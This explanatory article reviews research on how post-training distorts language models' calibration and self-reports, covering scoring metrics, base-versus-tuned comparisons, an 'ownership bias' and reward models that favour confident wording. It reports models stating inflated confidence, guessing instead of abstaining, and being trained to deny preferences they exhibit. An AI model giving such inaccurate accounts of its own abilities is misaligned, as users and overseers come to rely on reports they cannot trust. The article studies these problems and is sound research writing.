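# How post-training distorts what language models report about their own abilities

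## What a model reports about its abilities, and how accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program that generates text. Suppose a programmer pastes a broken function into a chat window and asks, "Can you fix this bug?", and the model replies that it can. That reply is a self-report, a statement a model makes about its own knowledge, limits, abilities or behaviour. It may be false, and one possible cause is post-training, the stage of development that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training shapes how the assistant talks, including how it talks about itself.

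The programmer could get four kinds of self-report from this exchange. If she asks what the model is good at, it may reply that it is an AI assistant that writes and debugs Python. This is a general statement about what it is and can do, and no single task will prove it right or wrong. If she asks how likely the model is to fix this function before it has tried, she gets a forecast of success. If she asks how sure it is of the patch after writing it, she gets confidence in an answer already given. She can also ask about its behaviour, such as whether the patch will contain a loop or whether it would write something else if she reworded the request. The replies are predictions of what the model will do, and they can be right even when the patch is wrong.

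Developers can teach a model general statements about itself with very little training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) published the full training recipe for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The team wrote the answers to 24 "hardcoded" prompts by hand and filtered out other responses that contained information about models or their developers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) counted 220 prompts about the model's identity among the 940,000 in the training set. The model sometimes claims that Ai2 also made other companies' models. The same few examples taught it a true statement about itself and a false one about other companies' models, which is a reason not to treat a correct general statement as a sign of self-knowledge.

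Researchers have good reasons to test a model's forecasts separately from its confidence in an answer it has already given. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that only an estimate made in advance helps in deciding whether to start a costly task, and that most research has looked at estimates made afterwards. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test suite for models' cognitive abilities, models give a yes-or-no judgment before they answer, so that the reasoning in the answer cannot influence the judgment. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that judged a finished solution were less well calibrated than agents that judged the task beforehand. Forecasts are harder to separate from later estimates in models that write out hidden reasoning before they reply, because these models can solve a short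 task in that reasoning and then "forecast" the result. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero on such tasks.

A model's predictions about its own behaviour can be checked against what it does. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a small Python task, measuring how deeply a string of parentheses nests, and asked how likely its code was to call the built-in function `max()`. The model put the chance at 92%, on the grounds that `max()` is the idiomatic choice, but used it in only one of five sampled solutions. Raw accuracy can overstate how well a model predicts itself. If its answers change under only 5% of edits to the prompt, it scores 95% by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a dummy predictor, a rule based only on the overall pattern of the model's behaviour,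 and credit only the improvement over it. Beating the dummy predictor does not show that the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text. When given a question, it may continue with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training data (Šekrst, 2026, *Who Put the I in AI?*).

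Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, usually comes first. The model continues the same kind of training on example dialogues in which a user asks and an assistant answers well. This makes the model's answers more like the examples by raising the probability of the words in the sample answers. In Tülu 3, many sample answers came from people or from GPT-4o, a stronger model. An 8-billion-parameter model that imitates them presumably also picks up whatever they imply about the speaker's competence, even though they reflect the competence of the person or model that wrote them.

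Next, developers train toward answers that somebody prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The reward model gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training fits the scores so that

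$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer people chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same sort of pairs without a separate reward model. Either way, the reward goes to what the judge likes, and the judge need not be a person: for Tülu 3 it was GPT-4o.

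A judge who spots a confident mistake may mark it down, so these methods can indirectly discourage false claims, but only those the judge recognizes as false. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training. They did not try to measure honesty, because that would require comparing what the model writes with what it believes, and they could not infer its beliefs.

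Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the judge and uses tasks that a program can check. Lambert and colleagues used it as the last stage of training, on about 30,000 prompts that included mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with constraints that software can test. The reward is 10 for a correct response and 0 for anything else, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A correct solution earns the same 10 whether it opens with "I am certain" or "I may well be wrong".

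*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) describes how post-training has since shifted from simple instruction tuning to multi-stage systems that mix all of these methods. But ordinary post-training doesn't compare a claim such as "I can fix this bug" with a record of how often the model fixes such bugs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one exception, in which Meta generates factual questions from the pretraining data, samples and scores the model's answers, then trains the model to refuse questit is unsure about. This ties refusals to measured knowledge, at least for facts. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and trains a model to judge, before it answers, whether it will succeed, though the training may also change the ability being judged.

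### Scoring a report

Before scoring a model's confidence, a researcher has to choose how to measure it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probability a model assigns to its own words (token probability), the confidence it states when asked, and behavioural signals such as hedging or refusing. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Users normally see only the text, so they rely on stated confidence and behaviour.

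A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. For example, two hypothetical models that each attempt ten bugs and fix five both have a success rate of 50%.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence on the five it fixes | 80% | 90% |
| Stated confidence on the five it fails | 80% | 70% |
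| Average confidence minus success rate | 30 points | 30 points |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over them, weighting each bin by its size:

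$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin and $N$ is the number of answers. The first model has one bin, with 80% confidence and 50% accuracy, so its ECE is 0.30. The second model has half its answers in a bin at 90% confidence, all correct (a gap of 0.10), and half in a bin at 70%, all wrong (a gap of 0.70), so its ECE is 0.40. The second model is worse by this measure, but the result depends on the bins. If a single wide bin covers both 70% and 90%, the second model's ECE is also 0.30.

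The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For the first model this is half of $0.2^2$ plus half of $0.8^2$, or 0.34. For the second it is half of $0.1^2$ plus half of $0.7^2$, or 0.25, which reverses the models' order. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason with better-calibrated confidence, notes that the Brier score breaks down into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. This breakdown explains the reversal. Uncertainty, the difficulty of predicting outcomes that are split evenly, adds 0.25 to both scores. Miscalibration adds 0.09 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. Resolution, the credit for giving different numbers to tasks that turn out differently, subtracts nothing for the first model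 and 0.25 for the second.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn success has higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is the fraction of these bets you win, with a tie counting as half a win. You win every bet with the second model, while every bet with the first is a tie.

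The second model is more useful despite its worse ECE, because a programmer who knows its record can give it the bugs it rates at 90% and keep the ones it rates at 70%. If she knows the first model's record, she can correct its 80% estimates to 50%, which is accurate on average but doesn't help her choose which bugs to give it. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model could add the same amount to every estimate and keep its score. A third model that estimated 50% every time would have a perfect ECE of 0 and the same Brier score as the second model, 0.25, but an AUROC of 0.5. No single number is enough, so Barkan and colleagues report both overestimation (predicted minus true success rate) and AUROC.

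Real models fall between the two invented ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical AUROC values for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. In the paper's simulation, withholding doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and still discarded about 28% at 0.85.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration. An earlier exception was OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which documented that RLHF had affected the model's calibration.

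### Why a report might be false

Suppose a model reports a 90% chance of fixing a bug but fails, and it also fails on most bugs of this kind. There are at least three explanations, and they require different remedies.

The network may contain no information about which bugs the model will fix. If so, rewording the question won't improve its forecast, and the base model's forecast should be no better.

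Alternatively, the model may have the knowledge, and training changed what it says. The information should then still appear in token probabilities, in the network's internal activity, or in the base model's answers. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) makes a related argument. It questions why anyone should trust what models report about their capabilities when developers train the same models to deny preferences they demonstrably exhibit. Šekrst, who traced where such denials enter training, declines to go that far. That caution seems right, because a deliberately trained denial shows that training can override an accurate report, but not that it has done so for forecasts about code.

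A third possibility is that the model repeats general text about AI systems rather than describing itself. Claude Opus 4.7's appeal to the "idiomatic" choice seems to fit this, since it describes what programmers tend to write. Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested the idea on behaviour such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool. Models' predictions about themselves correlated with what they did at 0.24, and their answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated at 0.28. The evidence is thinner for abilities, though *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numerical self-reports, cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which standardized self-assessments reflected how a model communicates rather than what it can do.

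Generic text could come from either phase of training, from web pages about AI or from the dialogues used in SFT. So even good evidence for this third explanation would not settle whether post-training causes the mistake. Only a comparison across training stages can show that, because if the base model makes the same mistake, post-training did not introduce it. As Šekrst points out, questioning a finished model shows the final result, not the stage that produced it. Outsiders don't have the earlier stages of the leading commercial models, but they do for a few open families, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from Ai2. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and the saved model from every stage.

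Comparing a model's self-reports before and after post-training is difficult. A base model that answers questions with more questions cannot easily state a confidence, so researchers may have to use its token probabilities instead. Part of any difference may then come from the change of method. A model's ability also changes during post-training. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model solved 76.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, after SFT, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RLVR. If it had forecast 85% at every stage, its forecast would have been 8.8 points too high after SFT and 2.6 points too low after RLVR.

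## Confidence before and after tuning in six open models

Multiple-choice questions remove part of this difficulty. A base model that cannot hold a conversation can still complete the line "Answer:" with a letter, so researchers can measure the probabilities that both it and the tuned model give to A, B, C and D.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested the calibration of Anthropic base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. The team then had the models judge their own answers. They sampled an answer, put it into a new prompt as a "proposed answer", asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true", called P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% when the prompt contained no examples,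 but reasonably calibrated when it contained 20. With those examples, the answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. So a base model can contain usable information about whether its own answer is correct.

As a side experiment, they looked at a model trained with RLHF from the same base models. It seemed badly miscalibrated, but one adjustment largely repaired it. A model computes a score $x_i$ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities, and a number called the temperature, $T$, controls how extreme those probabilities are:

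$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/T)}$$

Raising the temperature $T$ from 1 to 2.5 corrected the model's overconfidence on all three tests. With two options, this lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 95% to 76%, but never changes which option is most likely. RLHF had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the loss of calibration widely known. On part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, the probabilities that the pre-trained GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters closely matched its success rate, but those of the post-trained model did not. OpenAI compared the model only before and after post-training, so the result doesn't show which stage caused the change.

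*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the confidence five RLHF models stated when asked with how often each model gave the same answer in ten samples. The sampling measure stood in for probabilities that many companies did not release. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its ECE was 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.024 for GPT-4, compared with 0.140 and 0.078 for sampling. Exceptions included Claude 1 on science questions, where stated confidence had an ECE of 0.265, compared with 0.216 for sampling. The results don't show whether post-training had made stated confidence better or worse, because the team did not ask any base models for theirs.

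### Letter probabilities in three versions of each model

A "tuned" model here is the version the developer released, after all of its post-training. It has different weights from its base model, and people also prompt it differently, using a chat format that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, point out that earlier comparisons changed the weights and the prompt at once. To separate the two, they ran each model in three setups: the base model, the tuned model with the base model's plain prompt, and the tuned model in the chat format.

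They used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion), and tested them on MMLU. Two of the six look like this:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned, plain prompt | 68.8% | 0.118 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned, chat format | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 |
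| Gemma 3 4B, tuned, plain prompt | 57.0% | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned, chat format | 58.1% | 0.421 | 0.416 |

Across the six models, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points on average (0.131 on the scale in the table), and the chat format added another 2.7. Both increases appeared in every model. A change in ability does not explain this, because accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning. That would have lowered an overconfident model's ECE if its confidence had not changed.

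The effect of tuning varies a lot between models. Gemma 3 4B accounts for about 40% of the total increase from tuning, and without it the average is 9.3 points. Llama 3.1 70B lost only 2.2 points. In each family the larger model lost less than the smaller one, though three pairs are weak evidence of a trend. The relative effects of tuning and chat format also vary. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chat format did almost as much harm as the tuning.

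Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these scores as covering all four letters, but the numbers fit scores computed on the chosen letter alone. If all four counted, the squared errors on one question could add up to at most 2 when the model picks a wrong letter and at most 1 when it picks the right one. Gemma 3 4B in the chat format is right 58.1% of the time, so its Brier score, averaged over the four letters, could not exceed 0.36. The reported score is 0.416, about what a model would get if it were almost certain of every letter it picked and 42% of those letters were wrong. The ECE in the table is therefore best read as covering only the chosen answers.

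Base models score well on calibration even though nobody trains them for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that calibration is a by-product of learning to predict text. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its prediction error. This correction is simple, so training should find it. The argument also applies to SFT, which uses the same kind of loss, but not to RLHF, DPO or RLVR.

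The team sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters, while many tuned models were overconfident. Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, so post-training is not the only cause of miscalibration. The team also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained with SFT alone stayed better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated. This comparison covers only one model lineage, but it suggests that the damage occurs in the preference stage, where reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. The MMLU test of six models can't confirm this,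 because it compares each model only before and after all of post-training.

### Asking the models for their confidence

The finding that base models are well calibrated comes from the probabilities models assign to answer letters and from repeated samples. But the base models here did badly when asked to report their own confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options on every question, one at a time, in three ways. They measured P(True), asked for a percentage, and asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into numbers. The average ECE over the six models was:

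| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat format | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

The base models' stated percentages had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.17 and 0.52, and five of the six models would have earned a better Brier score by answering "50%" every time. When the researchers read P(True) instead, the ECE on the same options was only 0.02 to 0.19. Much of the information was therefore already in the network before post-training, but the percentages did not reflect it.

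The prediction argument may explain this. Learning to predict text pushes a base model to spread probability correctly over possible answers. But when the next piece of text is a percentage, the same training teaches the model which number a writer would probably put there, and writers don't know that model's success rate.

Tuning worsened calibration in this test for all six models and all three ways of asking. But these results aren't comparable with those for the letter probabilities, which must add up to 100% across the options. Here the model rates each option separately, and its four ratings need not add up to 100%. Three quarters of the options are also wrong by design, so a model that replied "25%" to everything would have a perfect ECE of 0, while one that replied "90%" to everything would have an ECE of 0.65. A general rise in confidence is therefore likely to raise a model's ECE,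 even if the higher numbers would be well calibrated for the answers it actually gives. For the same reason, the table doesn't contradict the finding by Tian and colleagues, who scored only answers that the models had chosen.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, ran the comparison that is missing here. They took base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, let each model pick an answer, and asked for the probability that this one answer was correct. Letter-based calibration got worse in all nine combinations of model and test, as in the larger study. The calibration of stated confidence improved in six of the nine. Llama 3.1 8B shows how this can happen:

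| | ARC-Easy (school science) | CommonsenseQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: accuracy | 82% | 71% | 64% |
| Base: average stated confidence | 49% | 47% | 48% |
| Tuned: accuracy | 82% | 76% | 68% |
| Tuned: average stated confidence | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| ECE of stated confidence, base | 0.330 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| ECE of stated confidence, tuned | 0.085 | 0.159 | 0.237 |

The base model's average confidence was about 50% on every test and the tuned model's was about 90%, regardless of difficulty. Tuning therefore appeared to fix the model's self-reports on the easy test, where 90% was nearly right, and to damage them on MMLU, where it was far too high.

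So the percentages that models stated were already faulty before post-training. Post-training raised them in most of these comparisons, and whether that made them less accurate depended on how often the judged answers were right. There is much stronger evidence that post-training harms letter probabilities, which started out good and got worse in every model that either team tested.

### The same answer from the assistant or from the user

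Kadavath and colleagues noted that a language model usually has no explicit indication of whether it wrote a piece of text or received it from someone else. Chat transcripts provide this information through markers that assign every line to a speaker. These markers can also affect how a model describes itself, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that they affect its confidence too.

To test this, they showed the tuned models identical answers in two positions. In the first, the user asks a question, an answer such as option B appears in the assistant's turn, and the user then asks how confident the model is in "your answer". In the second, the user includes both the question and option B in a message and asks about "the answer". They again tested all four options.

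Every model gave higher confidence to an answer in the assistant's turn than to one in the user's turn, whichever way it was asked. The average difference was 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. Individual differences ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B's phrases. The four confidences for one question should total 100%. Depending on the way of asking, they totaled 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn. GPT-5.2 also gave higher confidence to answers in the assistant's turn on MMLU, by 8 to 22 points.

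The direction is surprising because tuned models are known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If sycophancy had dominated, the models would have rated the user's answers higher.

The researchers call the effect an ownership bias, but the model didn't choose most of its "own" answers in this test. The researchers placed every option in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have picked. They varied where the answer appeared in the transcript, whether it was called "your answer" or "the answer", and the number of turns. They think the model treats an answer in its turn as one it must have had reason to give. That inference is sensible in ordinary use, where the model did choose the answer and is right more often than a random option would be. It fails in this test because many of the answers placed in the assistant's turn are wrong, so the test probably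 exaggerates the harm.

The team's other tests are closer to ordinary use. The models judged a single answer, with no list of options, on grade-school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions rewritten without choices. The differences in confidence were smaller but still averaged between 7.5 and 19.6 points.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found a related effect with answers that a model had actually given. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice attributed to another model and could change its answer. It switched in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible in the transcript, and in 32.5% when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". With the answer visible and the advice blanked out, it never switched. This supports the view that seeing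 an earlier answer makes a model more likely to keep it. This comparison can't show whether the model keeps the answer because it is its own, since it did not include the same answer coming from someone else.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

The result suggests a way to improve calibration without retraining, which is to put the model's answer into a user message and ask for confidence there. In the four-option test, this lowered the average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages, and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases.

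After tuning, the phrases were better calibrated than the base models' phrases (0.340), but P(True) was still about twice as far off as in the base models. The percentages came close to the base models' 0.393, which was already poor, and answering "50%" every time would still have scored better. The gains varied between models. With phrases, Qwen3 4B improved from 0.545 to 0.134, while Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 0.451 to 0.426. In the tests without answer options, the average improvement was between 6 and 18 points.

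Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the remedy with ECE and the Brier score, not AUROC, so it may have lowered every confidence estimate without better separating right answers from wrong ones. They also report that the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers were hard to tell apart.

If the base model's letter probabilities are well calibrated, they can also be used to correct the tuned model's. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the tuned model's temperature until its probabilities resemble the base model's. The method needs no answer key. It uses only questions on which both models pick the same answer, because on the rest the base model's confidence is in a different answer. On MMLU it reduced the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% from fitting the temperature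 to questions with known answers. The base model can also come from another developer. With Gemma 3 12B's base model as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. The method corrects the probabilities that software reads from the model, but doesn't change the percentage the model gives when a user asks how sure it is.

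## Training rewards that favour sounding sure

Comparisons of base and released models show that post-training usually raises stated confidence, but they don't show why. One possible cause is the reward used in RLHF. If the reward model scores confident answers higher, the language model can increase its reward by sounding surer, without getting more questions right.

### Reward models prefer high confidence

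In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They had the reward models score two copies of the same response that differed only in the number in a final line such as "Confidence: 9". The number was chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

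The reward models consistently preferred the copy of a response with the higher confidence score, even when the response was the worse one of its pair. When the team put a low score on the better response and a high score on the worse one, the models chose the worse response far more often than without scores. This happened with both a separate reward model and a model trained by DPO, which also works as a reward model. Answer quality can't explain a preference between two copies of the same answer, but the source of the preference is less clear, because the data used to train reward models rarely contain confidence scores. The models may have learned to favour an assured tone and applied that to numbers.

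The effect on the trained language model depends on what the training rewards. Leng and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same model after PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They ran six tests, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. By this estimate, PPO raised average confidence in all twelve comparisons, but by at most 2.3 points, and the SFT model's average confidence was already between 86% and 99%. ECE fell in nine of the twelve because accuracy usually rose more than confidence did. The paper's statement that PPO worsens calibration fits Mistral 7B better. Without step-by-step reasoning, that model's ECE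 rose in five of six tests, though by less than two points.

A control run gives stronger evidence. The ordinary PPO prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had none to score. The control run used the same reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. Afterwards, Llama's average stated confidence was between 96% and 100% on every test. When it answered directly, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, so its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

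Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of responses with high and low confidence. It teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average of recent scores, $\bar r$:

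$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. An answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% and gains 0.8 at 10%.

Llama 3 8B's direct answers on CommonsenseQA show the effect of each method:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
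|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

PPO-C brought confidence down to about the right level on this test, but it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than SFT had. Both corrections tie confidence to the reward model's score for the answer instead of checking it against an answer key, so a wrong answer that scores well still earns a bonus for confidence. Llama solved only about 10% of GSM8K's mathematics problems when it had to answer without writing out its working, and after PPO-C it still stated roughly 90% confidence.

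The team also adapted PPO-M to DPO, which cut the ECE of Mistral 7B's direct answers on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.051. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data cut it to 0.116, so the confidence scores account for only about half of the improvement.

### Why guessing pays

A reward can encourage guessing even if no human or machine judge prefers a confident tone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

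This kind of ignorance arises before post-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model must make some errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual scoring rule discourages that.

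Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. The score doesn't depend on stated confidence, so "It's 7 March" and "I'm 1% sure it's 7 March" earn the same.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ points. Answering beats abstaining only if

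$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Kalai and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer to $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the chance of being right above which the model should answer. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9, though they mistakenly print 2 for the 75% threshold. They want existing benchmarks to include the threshold in their instructions. A developer could then check whether a model abstains more as the threshold rises, without asking it for a percentage.

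Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software patches work. The exception, WildBench, grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a helpful answer that contains invented facts.

Their argument is about incentives, and they did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, by influencing which ones developers build and release. RLVR applies the same rule during training, because only correct responses earn a reward. The algebra explains why a model would guess, but not why it would call its guess certain, since an honest "1% sure" carries no penalty either.

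### A reward for accurate confidence

A penalty for errors teaches a model when to answer, but not which percentage to state. The Brier score can do that. Suppose the model states confidence $q$ in an answer whose true chance of being right is $p$, and earns $1-(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average reward is

$$1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

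Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.76 on average if it states 60%, and 0.60 if it states 100%. A score that is best on average when the model states its true chance of being right is called a proper scoring rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, since a constant estimate can bring it to zero.

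Used alone, this reward can favour wrong answers. The term $p(1-p)$ is zero both for an answer that is certainly right and for one that is certainly wrong, so a model could earn the maximum reward by giving a certainly wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness prevents this. The reward $y-(q-y)^2$ averages $p^2$ when the model states its true chance of being right, so an answer more likely to be right always earns more on average. In theory, then, the model loses no reward by stating its confidence accurately.

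### What verifiable rewards do to confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness alone. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each problem, here eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. During training, the average probability that the model assigned to its own answers rose from about 88% to over 98%.

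Averaged over five sets of competition problems, the results were:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The overconfidence column covers only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By the paper's definition, this measure could never exceed ECE, so the published figures are presumably averages over those bins alone.

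The model was badly overconfident before RLVR, and whether the training made things worse depends on the measure. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved for both token probabilities and stated confidence, largely because the model solved more problems. But where token probabilities were too high, the gap between them and accuracy grew. Stated confidence came closer to accuracy on average, but it became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

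Training with a correctness reward favours removing all probability from wrong responses. A model that becomes this certain on its training problems may stay certain on new ones that it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that such training inevitably leads to overconfidence. They go too far in stating that the best strategy is to put all probability on a single correct response, because a model that splits its probability between two correct solutions earns just as much.

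Their other argument is more convincing. If a model's most confident answers are also right more often, training it to be right makes those answers more common and raises its average confidence. But an overconfident model has to become less confident to be better calibrated, so a single reward for both accuracy and calibration pushes its confidence both up and down.

The DCPO method rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for everything before the marker depends on whether the answer is correct. The reward for the confidence depends on how close it is to a target, which combines the result of this answer with the share of the group's answers that were right. The target includes the group's share because a single result is always 0 or 1, and the reward uses the plain distance from the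 target instead of its square. With single results alone, this reward would push the model toward stating 0% or 100%.

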